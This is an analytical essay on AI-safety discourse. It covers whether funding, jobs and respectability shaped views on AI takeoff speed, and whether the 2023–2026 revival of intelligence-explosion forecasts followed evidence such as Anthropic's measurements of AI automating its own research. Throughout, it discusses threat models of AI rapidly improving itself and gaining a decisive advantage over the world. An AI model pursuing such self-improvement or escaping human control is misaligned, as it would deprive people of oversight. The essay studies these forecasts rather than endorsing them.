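Only Altman clearly moved towards gradualism after he had a company to run. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), written before OpenAI existed, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and pointed out how little human brains differ from those of chimpanzees. He thought people might be a single algorithm away from machine intelligence, and that things "could get out of control very quickly". But he added in the same sentence that progress might instead be so gradual that we barely noticed it. By 2023 he had moved towards this gradual view.

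Scaling could explain Altman's change of mind just as well as commerce could. He wrote that OpenAI's founders had not expected scale to matter as much as it did. When they realised that it did, they also saw that a non-profit could not raise enough money, so they changed the company's structure. The discovery that progress came from ever larger models made gradual improvement more plausible at about the same time as it made OpenAI need investors and products, so we can't tell from the dates which of the two changed his view.

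The others mostly seem to have held their views before they took laboratory jobs. Amodei's remarks from 2013 are the best evidence, because he was then a biophysicist with no AI employer to please. They are tentative, though, and he offered his point about testing partly as a reply that somebody might make. Karnofsky said more firmly on the same occasion that powerful AI would come after many opportunities for "testing and discovery that are just impossible now". He thought the hard problems should be solved in a future laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI", and that trying to solve them by pure theory was premature.

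Steinhardt shared many of Amodei's objections to MIRI but became a university professor, so he evidently didn't need a company job to find experiments more promising than theory. In 2013 he also thought that AI systems below human level would not much affect the development of later ones. Christiano's case for slow takeoff rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that mediocre AI systems will already be speeding up research. So a preference for experiments did not automatically come with a belief in slow takeoff.

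Five well-known people are not a representative sample of laboratory staff. Junior employees may have been easier to influence because they had less reputation of their own to rely on. People who thought a laboratory's work reckless would also seldom apply, and some of those who came to think so would leave. Those who stayed would then publish with more computing power and public attention than MIRI had.

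### Laboratory staff who expected rapid change

Many laboratory staff expected powerful AI early. If their jobs had made them complacent, they should have expected it late and without much upheaval. Daniel remembered rumours of short timelines at OpenAI. Anthropic says that many of its staff have thought very rapid progress likely since they worked out the scaling laws in 2019. In 2023 it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and warned that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected.

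Anthropic also wondered whether its work on AI had biased it towards expecting too much from AI too soon. One would fear the opposite bias from people trying to sound reassuring.

This counts heavily against the idea that laboratory jobs simply made people calmer about AI, but less against the commercial explanation, because short timelines are good for business too. An investor is more likely to fund a company that expects to transform the economy within ten years than within eighty. In Altman's argument, short timelines are a reason to build AI now, and slow takeoff is a reason to think that doing so is safe. An employee who expected AI soon and a sudden takeoff would have found it much harder to explain why they were helping to build it.

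### Safety organisations and laboratory wealth

Some people would discount everything laboratories say about risk. In 2023 a reader of Soares's comments compared AI developers to oil companies in the climate debate and suggested that they should have little part in public discussion of AI safety. Another reader thought it dangerous to exclude the people who build powerful AI from discussions about making it safer. The first reader then explained that developers should join private discussions but not lead public ones.

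By 2026 the concern extended to organisations outside the companies. Anthropic's valuation had reached $380 billion that February, and its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum expected much of this money, together with employees' donations, to go to AI safety organisations, including some that evaluate Anthropic. If thousands of donors share an employer, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success, groups whose work suits the company will tend to grow faster than groups that want to stop it, even if nobody gives an order. The writer compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

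The essay also describes how an employee's idea of safety may slowly come to match the company's. This feels like learning to the employee, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it is. A commenter thought that who the company hired probably mattered more, because it had attracted believers from the start.

There are reasonable replies to this. Donors may only be paying for work they already believed in, and Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, some of them about the company's own safety policy. Governments and foundations independent of the industry have also begun to fund the field. The writer accepted that this outside funding might grow enough to remove the problem, and made testable predictions. If the worry is justified, wealth from Anthropic should supply more than 40 per cent of AI safety non-profits' funding within five years, and groups that call for binding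 limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The writer will have been wrong if more than half the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

This money came too late to influence views on takeoff between 2016 and 2022. It could affect later views, perhaps by moving people away from expecting a slow takeoff, since many of the new donors work for a company that expects very fast AI progress.

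## Whether the wish to be taken seriously shaped what was said

Besides money and jobs, people in AI safety wanted professors, officials and company managers to listen to them. Warning such people that a machine might take over the world within days could easily end the conversation. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff could keep expecting it but stop mentioning it. Their public statements would then show what they thought an audience would accept, which may differ from what they believed.

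This kind of reticence can change what a field believes, because newcomers learn what the field thinks from its public statements. Suppose 50 insiders each give a sudden takeoff a 50 per cent chance but discuss only gradual scenarios in public. Another 150 people read those discussions, conclude that the chance is about 20 per cent, and join. The field's average estimate falls from 50 to 27.5 per cent, although no insider has changed their mind. Some insiders may later change their minds too, after years of defending only the part of their view that outsiders would accept.

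### The 2015 conference and open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, where they met economists, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody's statements would be shared without permission. One three-hour session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk were among the speakers, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hanson, Christiano and Grace also attended the conference.

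The participants helped to draft a public list of research priorities, which became the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the list. It calls AI "beneficial" if it is good for society, and "robust" if people can count on those benefits because the system does what they want. It begins with unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then describes ways an AI system can fail. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.

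Russell and colleagues argued that a "non-negligible" chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks was enough to justify modest spending on safety research, just as home insurance makes sense without a high chance of fire. They did not claim that such AI was likely or would arrive suddenly. They discussed self-improving AI as a problem of verification, which means proving that a system has certain properties. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system can't be used in the obvious way to show that a similar system is reliable, so it is hard to guarantee anything about an AI that rewrites itself many times. People at MIRI would have recognised this as one of their main worries about an intelligence explosion, but a computer scientist who had never heard of MIRI could read the same passage as a hard question in logic.

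Russell and colleagues also described AI research as "progressing steadily" and said that even small improvements were worth large sums, which attracted more investment. This resembles the account of progress that Christiano later used to argue for slow takeoff. But the letter was meant for signatories with very different views about takeoff, so its drafters had good reason not to take sides. They also didn't hide the conference's discussion of an intelligence explosion. That October the institute published the conference programme, including the title of that session and slides from three of its four speakers.

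The outreach quickly brought attention and money. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists coverage by outlets including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *WIRED*, and announces a $10 million donation from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the private conference had explored AI's "future opportunities and societal challenges".

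The insurance argument may have misled some people about what its users believed. It is meant to persuade someone who thinks the danger is small, but a reader can easily assume the person making it thinks so too. Ten years later, a forum commenter reported that readers of blogs critical of effective altruism very often believed the movement worried about AI only because of a small chance of a terrible outcome. Many of those readers also thought this was a dishonest way to argue. Nate Soares answered that hardly anyone who had studied the subject thought the danger was small, and that people who fell back on this argument were doing harm.

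### Public wording and private estimates

In 2017 Finland's foreign ministry worked with the Future of Humanity Institute to produce a report on existential risk. It said many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence within the next century. It also cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

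"Within the next century" sounds much later than 2034, the middle estimate in Toby Ord's private exercise with the institute's staff that year. But the date in the survey was 2040, only six years after the staff's estimate, so officials who read the whole passage were not badly misled about timelines.

The Finns would have learned much less about takeoff. The survey's answer is consistent with superintelligence arriving either a week or 29 years after human-level AI. Quoting other experts is the cautious way to write for a government, but here it left out the question on which Bostrom and Hanson disagreed. The omission doesn't show that the staff had a firm view on takeoff and kept it from the Finns.

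In 2023, Sam Altman asked people to review a draft of OpenAI's statement about its plans, in which he wanted access to artificial general intelligence to be "widely and fairly shared". *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, apparently by Soares, objects that early systems of this kind could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, and compares equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". This is another difference between public and private language, but it reflects a disagreement between two people, and the comments are now public. To show that someone was being reticent, we would need two statements about takeoff by the same person, one for outsiders and one for colleagues.

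### Reasons for keeping quiet

The best-known account of deliberate secrecy concerns timelines. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this confidential. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was very dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy significantly affected what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled to others.

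This is one person's memory, seven years later, of an event whose speakers the commenter could not name. It fits William MacAskill's memory of the year before. The commenter wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Publishing it lets the writer keep the text private now and prove later what it said. If the speakers had done this, outsiders could now check whether they really expected AI so soon.

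If the account is accurate, the speakers feared starting a race rather than looking foolish. Ajeya Cotra seems to have had a similar concern in 2020. She released her timelines report as a draft and asked people not to spread it widely in a simplified form. She later said some people had worried that a polished, official-looking version would increase interest in making AI more capable.

Such fears had some basis. Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that MIRI had helped create the race by telling people that AI would be enormously powerful and then destroy the world, because investors paid more attention to the first part. He also blamed MIRI for introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting Musk and Altman interested in AI. Buck Shlegeris thought this was quite unfair to MIRI. Even if MIRI deserves no blame, someone who had seen wealthy people react to warnings by founding AI companies could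 reasonably decide to say less.

Rohin Shah apparently had a third reason for avoiding the subject. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's beliefs, he said that nobody knew when powerful AI would arrive and that arguing about it often divided people and wasted time, so he ignored timelines where he could. A newcomer might easily have taken this silence for confidence that AI was far away.

Concern for respectability influenced at least one researcher's thinking. They wrote on a forum that their academic peers had seemed to disapprove of taking AI safety seriously, or of giving even a 20 per cent chance that scaling would lead to powerful AI. The pressure probably made it harder for them to feel what their own beliefs implied, and it delayed their move into full-time safety work. They admitted that they also hadn't thought long enough to make their beliefs consistent. This first-hand account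 is better evidence than a guess about other people's motives, though it too concerns timelines and risk rather than takeoff speed.

### What could be said in polite company

Yudkowsky's public message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Effective altruists more often say that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of disaster is worryingly high. Luke Muehlhauser understood Yudkowsky to think that effective altruists chose the milder wording largely because of what people can say "in polite company".

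Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, replied that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He became more agnostic when he also considered other people's opinions and how comparable cases had turned out. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly in how confident they thought anyone could be about poorly understood technology in circumstances nobody can foresee.

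Modesty is a sincere reason for speaking mildly, but it can mislead people if speakers don't explain which estimate they are giving. Suppose several researchers' own arguments suggest a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. Out of modesty, each moves halfway towards an outside view of 10 per cent and says "35 per cent". A newcomer assumes that 35 per cent reflects the arguments alone and moves halfway towards the same outside view, reaching 22.5 per cent. Everyone has been honest, but the newcomer has repeated a correction the researchers had already made.

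In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky calls Open Philanthropy's staff very earnest people who failed to keep their beliefs from being influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He does not accuse them of lying. Influence of this kind is harder to test for than concealment, because people whose beliefs have shifted in this way will sincerely say they believe what they said.

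In 2026, Rob Bensinger of MIRI alleged that effective altruists tended to put a strategic spin on their statements, and that people around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's Dario Amodei played down their concerns to avoid looking like alarmists. Alexander replied that Amodei had publicly given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Holden Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying. Alexander conceded that Open Philanthropy was "pretty careful" about its public wording.

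Shlegeris wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had never made him feel pressure to play down his concerns. He accepted that some effective altruists were shy or evasive about their beliefs, but thought the funder's AI staff were less so than many others. His testimony is good evidence that the funder did not have a general policy of keeping people quiet. But he mostly agreed with these staff, and people who agree with a funder are less likely to notice pressure.

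Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, claimed that the funder had stopped supporting people because they spoke in ways its main donor disliked. Shlegeris thought this described the funder's decisions poorly, though he regretted that Habryka's organisation had lost its grants. Bensinger apologised for confusing phrasing and for mixing present leaders' views with older habits in the movement. He said he had not relied mainly on first-hand conversations, but he still thought much of his criticism was right.

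### The case for speaking bluntly

In 2025 Soares argued that people who understood the dangers of AI were being cowardly about what they said. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more willing than they were to discuss an intelligence explosion, and answered that recursive self-improvement and superintelligence were a much bigger worry and that the process could begin in as little as three years.

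Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised making it much more explicit about the threat of extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations.

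Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried being blunt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before publication they asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, although some of the officials praised it privately. A friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept, but still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

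The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to the introduction to Persuasion's interview *Nate Soares*. But the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described the public in March 2026 as having moved on from such warnings to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, though Soares had not. The book's reception shows that a blunt warning could find readers and respectable supporters after ChatGPT, but it is much weaker evidence of how officials would have reacted in 2016, when they had seen far less of what AI could do.

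Even Yudkowsky worried about credibility. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had sacrificed it by titling their scenario of rapid AI progress *AI 2027*, because the title would look bad if 2027 passed uneventfully. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained.

Soares also urged safety researchers at AI companies to say in interviews that they wished the whole industry would stop, if that was what they thought. A researcher at Google DeepMind, apparently Neel Nanda, answered that someone who did this might lose permission to give interviews. He said listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He was sad that people who didn't assume this might draw wrong conclusions from his recent podcast appearance, but thought the trade-off was worth it. Soares thought cheerful interviews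 about safety research gave the public the false impression that scientists had the danger under control.

### How much of this was about takeoff

Most of these disputes were about when AI will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster. Tom Davidson's report was the only document on takeoff that anyone suspected had been held back, and that suspicion seems unfounded. Nobody seems to have given an example of someone who privately expected a fast takeoff while publicly predicting a slow one.

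The 2015 outreach could still have indirectly helped the slow-takeoff view spread. It came before most of the shift toward that view, and it presented AI safety as something machine-learning researchers could work on without believing in an intelligence explosion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did the same the following year. Some of the researchers who joined would have already expected a gradual takeoff. But anyone could buy *Superintelligence* or read Yudkowsky online, so the mild public language did not keep newcomers from finding the older, fast-takeoff view.

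Christiano's version of slow takeoff was also a poor choice for anyone who mainly wanted to impress outsiders. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, noted that most economists consider even 6 per cent annual growth in world output implausible this century. Christiano's test requires about three times that rate. An economist new to the debate would have found slow takeoff very strange, though it may have sounded sensible beside Yudkowsky's scenario.

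## Whether opinion followed evidence when intelligence-explosion views returned

From about 2023, people in AI safety began to argue again that AI might soon speed up its own development enough to fit years of progress into months. The return of this view helps test whether evidence or fashion better explains the earlier shift towards expecting a slow takeoff. If evidence drives belief in this field, people should have changed their views when measurements showed AI speeding up AI research, and by about as much as those measurements justified. Fashion would instead have led them to change their views when prominent people, funders and laboratories did, even without new measurements.

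Changes of opinion in 2026 don't clearly show whether people were responding to evidence or to social pressure, because AI companies employ many of the prominent people and also hold most of the measurements. When a company's co-founder publishes a new opinion and new figures within a month of each other, both explanations predict that others will adopt the opinion. The years before 2026 are more informative because the arguments for an intelligence explosion returned before the companies had published much data.

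### The revived views

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to about 2027, when he thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job. A company could then run a huge number of copies, and they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a similar course month by month. A fictional company automates programming early in 2027, uses the resulting systems to automate research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

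Forethought, a non-profit research group in Oxford, supplied much of the theory. Tom Davidson, who had moved there from Open Philanthropy, thinks the top researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI may number only in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with AI systems as good as those people could run thousands or millions of them. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argued in 2025 that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour, human and AI together, would still grow far faster than before.

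### When the loop accelerates

A million extra researchers achieve little if the remaining discoveries are too hard. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson reduced this problem to one number, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling takes more work than the last. If *r* is above 1, meaning that doubling the research more than doubles efficiency, the workforce grows faster than the work required and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the work required grows faster and progress slows. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

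| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of successive doublings in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |

When *r* is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months, but when *r* is 1.2 it takes about nine years. So progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, but it could still be slow for a long time. A fast takeoff requires either an *r* well above 1 or short first doublings. In another Forethought paper from 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden thought the loop would probably fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, but probably not more than ten.

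Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI research done by AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep progress steady. For AI they use a value of about 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.

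The loop can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. If a training method has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, making that step a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think AI may get much better at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, with little effect on the wider economy. Some new algorithms also help only on larger computers, so better software might be of limited use without more chips.

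In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that experts disagree wildly about whether obstacles like these would stop the loop. On the economists' account, an explosion depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, whereas Good thought in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow.

### Continuity without slowness

None of these revived views requires a sudden jump in capability. Aschenbrenner extends trend lines, *AI 2027* describes a series of gradually better systems, and Forethought's curves are smooth. In these accounts, the explosion happens inside a company with an enormous stock of chips, after years of visible progress, whereas Yudkowsky in 2008 could imagine it starting with one obscure machine. These writers accept Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI comes before a very powerful one, but not his conclusion that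 the worse AI will spend years transforming the economy.

On a forum in 2026, someone asked what evidence from the previous eight years had changed anybody's mind about takeoff speeds. World output had not doubled in four years or shown any clear effect of AI, so by Christiano's measure takeoff had not started and nobody had yet seen how fast it would go. Another participant thought it had started, because AI systems were better than most people at some tasks and were speeding up programming and mathematics. The reply was that Christiano had expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world already in upheaval, and the world of 2026 was not in upheaval. Anyone who thought takeoff had begun, or expected something like *AI 2027*, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

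A four-year doubling of world output that began in late 2026 would end in late 2030. If output first doubled within a single year before then, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test. But the test could also classify much the same events as a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 but took ten years to rebuild the world's factories, output might well double over four years before it doubled in one.

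Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by how fast physical technology progresses once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. In a fast takeoff, as she describes it, software improvements alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while batteries and spacecraft hardly improve. That AI then makes centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. In a slow takeoff, the feedback loop of AI improving AI gets going only when AI has also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. That takes longer and gives more warning, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect no takeoff at all.

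"Slow" has therefore come to include some very fast change. Someone who has always expected a takeoff of about two years could have seemed like a gradualist compared with Yudkowsky in 2018 and an alarmist compared with these sceptics in 2026. Part of the apparent revival may come from people whose opinions stayed the same while the views they were compared with changed.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants people to rely much less on the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". He called the concepts very unclear and Christiano's definition arbitrary. He thought people also attach other ideas to the terms, such as that a slow takeoff will alert the public or make alignment much easier. He would rather ask how much time separates particular milestones, such as automating programming, automating all AI research, automating nearly the whole economy, and increasing the Earth's energy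 output a thousandfold. One person agreed in reply that the names were bad but defended the distinction between smooth and sharp progress, which had been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years. That person warned that replacing the distinction with dates would turn a debate about how AI works into shallow forecasting.

In terms of Larsen's milestones, the newer intelligence-explosion scenarios place the automation of AI research early, as did most of the researchers interviewed in 2025. That change alone is enough to turn the slow takeoff Christiano described into a fast one.

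### Byrnes's case for a sudden leap

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defended a view much closer to the original one. He does not think language models will ever scale to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a new kind of AI, which a small team with modest hardware might take from unimpressive to superintelligent before anyone else could react. If he is right, the smooth improvement of language models is weak evidence about how fast takeoff will be.

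He estimates that over 95 per cent of the field disagrees with him about this. Many of them would admit, if he asked directly, that the methods might change a lot before superintelligence arrives, but they answered every other question as though the methods would not change much. He also complained that they laughed that anyone had ever believed the old scenario, instead of asking whether it was true.

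Byrnes was on the losing side, as Thane Ruthenis had been when he made the same complaint two years earlier. If their complaint is accurate, ridicule still discouraged people from challenging the gradual view in 2025, although talk of an intelligence explosion had become respectable again. People could now expect a very fast takeoff without embarrassment as long as they thought it would come from language models and big companies.

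One researcher answered him with probability estimates instead of ridicule. The researcher put the chance at about 3 per cent that a team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had powerful AI. In a real forecast, they would raise that figure slightly out of deference to people who thought the scenario more likely. They saw a 10 per cent chance of a jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and thought people in AI safety tended to underrate this possibility. They expected takeoff to last between six months and a few years.

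The same researcher thought the massive investment that had gone into early AI systems favoured a slower takeoff by about two to one, because the gradual view had predicted it and the sudden view had predicted nothing in particular about it. At that strength, someone who gave the sudden view a 50 per cent chance should lower that to 33 per cent, and someone who gave it 90 per cent should lower that only to 82. The researcher had let an observation change their view by a stated and modest amount, and had moved away from the sudden view as it was returning.

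Another participant named a test in advance. They expected growth in computing power to slow by about 2030 to 2032, and easily available training text to run out at around the same time. If language models had not automated AI research by then, the participant would conclude that a new kind of AI was probably necessary and that takeoff would probably be faster.

### What the companies measured

Aschenbrenner, Forethought and *AI 2027* all made their case before there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. When Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were, as Cunningham and colleagues put it, "not conclusively larger than 0". An influential study that year by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. As with the scaling laws, some people held the belief before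 the measurements existed, though they did have benchmarks that showed AI improving quickly and an argument about where this would lead.

Much more evidence appeared on 4 June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports figures from inside the company.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | In 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May | Counts lines, not their value |
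| Code each engineer merged per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much by the second quarter | Almost certainly overstates productivity |
| How much faster Claude could make a small training program run | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April | Real training would not speed up this much |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than the researcher had | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course |

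The last measure comes closest to testing the judgement an AI would need to direct its own research. It covers 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher could have chosen better. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and Claude's suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also had Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

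In March, 130 Anthropic staff estimated how much more they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was probably lower. It considers the likeliest future to be one in which AI does most of the work and people still choose the direction, and it says human code review has already become a bottleneck. It answers the objection that Claude lacks good research judgement by arguing that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic uses this description to explain why AI could take over the work, although gradualists once cited it as a reason to think no system would suddenly improve itself.

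These figures show that AI does much of the work at one company, but not that the loop is accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws this distinction, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A system has to help make a successor that can produce a similar improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources, and this has to continue from one system to the next. Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, to include cases in which people still do almost all the work. The process is clearly under way by Ord's definition, but nobody has yet shown that it meets the stricter standard.

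Two later announcements from Anthropic show why the difference matters. Using ratings made by its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two results are compatible, because if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

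Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop had become strong enough to sustain itself. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, making training about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. With *r* at about 1, progress sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least about 15 per cent (1/6.5) more productive.

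Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave engineers no help then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has added about 9 per cent to their productivity. Engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the gain from each point seems to be rising.

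The answer depends heavily on the inputs. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But the fourfold gain was self-reported by employees, and it concerned Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain works out at only about 4 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds.

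Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Forecasters had also been cautious before most of these figures came out. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

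By October 2026, there was good evidence that AI could do much more of the work of AI research than it could two years earlier, but weak evidence about whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Someone following the evidence should have become considerably more confident that AI research would be automated soon, but only somewhat more confident that takeoff would be fast.

### Who changed their mind

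Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the clearest accounts of a change of mind. In May, he wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that he had "reluctantly" come to think there was a better than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, AI could build its own successor with no human involvement. He based this on public information, including the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete, which had risen from about 6 hours of a person's work in 2025 to about 12 in 2026. Many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a few hours. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave revised dates for AGI in July and set out seven pieces of evidence from that year in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

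| Person | When | View | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2025 | AI could fit years of software progress into less than one | Had a similar model by December 2021 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Superintelligence could follow within a year of automated programming | Already argued in 2020 that people were too confident of slow takeoff |
| Byrnes | 2025 | A new kind of AI will cause a sudden leap | Says he still believes what he believed before |
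| Researcher who answered Byrnes | 2025 | Takeoff will last six months to a few years | Moved slightly towards slow takeoff because of the scale of investment |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028 | Cites public evidence of what AI can do |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | New dates for artificial general intelligence | Cites evidence from 2026 |

Most of the people who led the revival had not changed their minds. They had expected or modelled a fast takeoff while slow takeoff was the common view, and found a larger audience later. That counts against the idea that they were following a fashion, but it doesn't explain why their audience grew. Clark and Wiblin did change their minds, and both cited recent evidence, but they revised when they expected AI to reach a certain level, not how fast they expected it to improve after that. The same is true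 of Holden Karnofsky, who brought his date for transformative AI forward by almost thirty years between 2021 and 2025. Only the researcher who answered Byrnes reported changing their view of takeoff itself, and they had moved toward expecting a slower one.

Six people are a poor sample, and people who explain their views in public may be unusually careful about evidence. The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers are broader, but answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, so any large change in those researchers' views came later.

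### Whether the revival is a fashion

By 2026 it was no longer eccentric to expect an intelligence explosion. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) described the idea that superintelligence will arrive soon after AI automates its own research as "almost the default story of AI progress" and as the strategy of the companies pursuing it, though he argued that automating research is not enough. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that every frontier laboratory has publicly named AI agents that build their successors as a milestone. Newcomers could therefore pick up the idea from the most powerful organisations in the field without working through it, as newcomers in 2019 could pick up slow takeoff from Christiano. Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki wrote about the possibility with Clark and others in September, and their names will persuade many people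 who never check whether the feedback conditions for an explosion hold.

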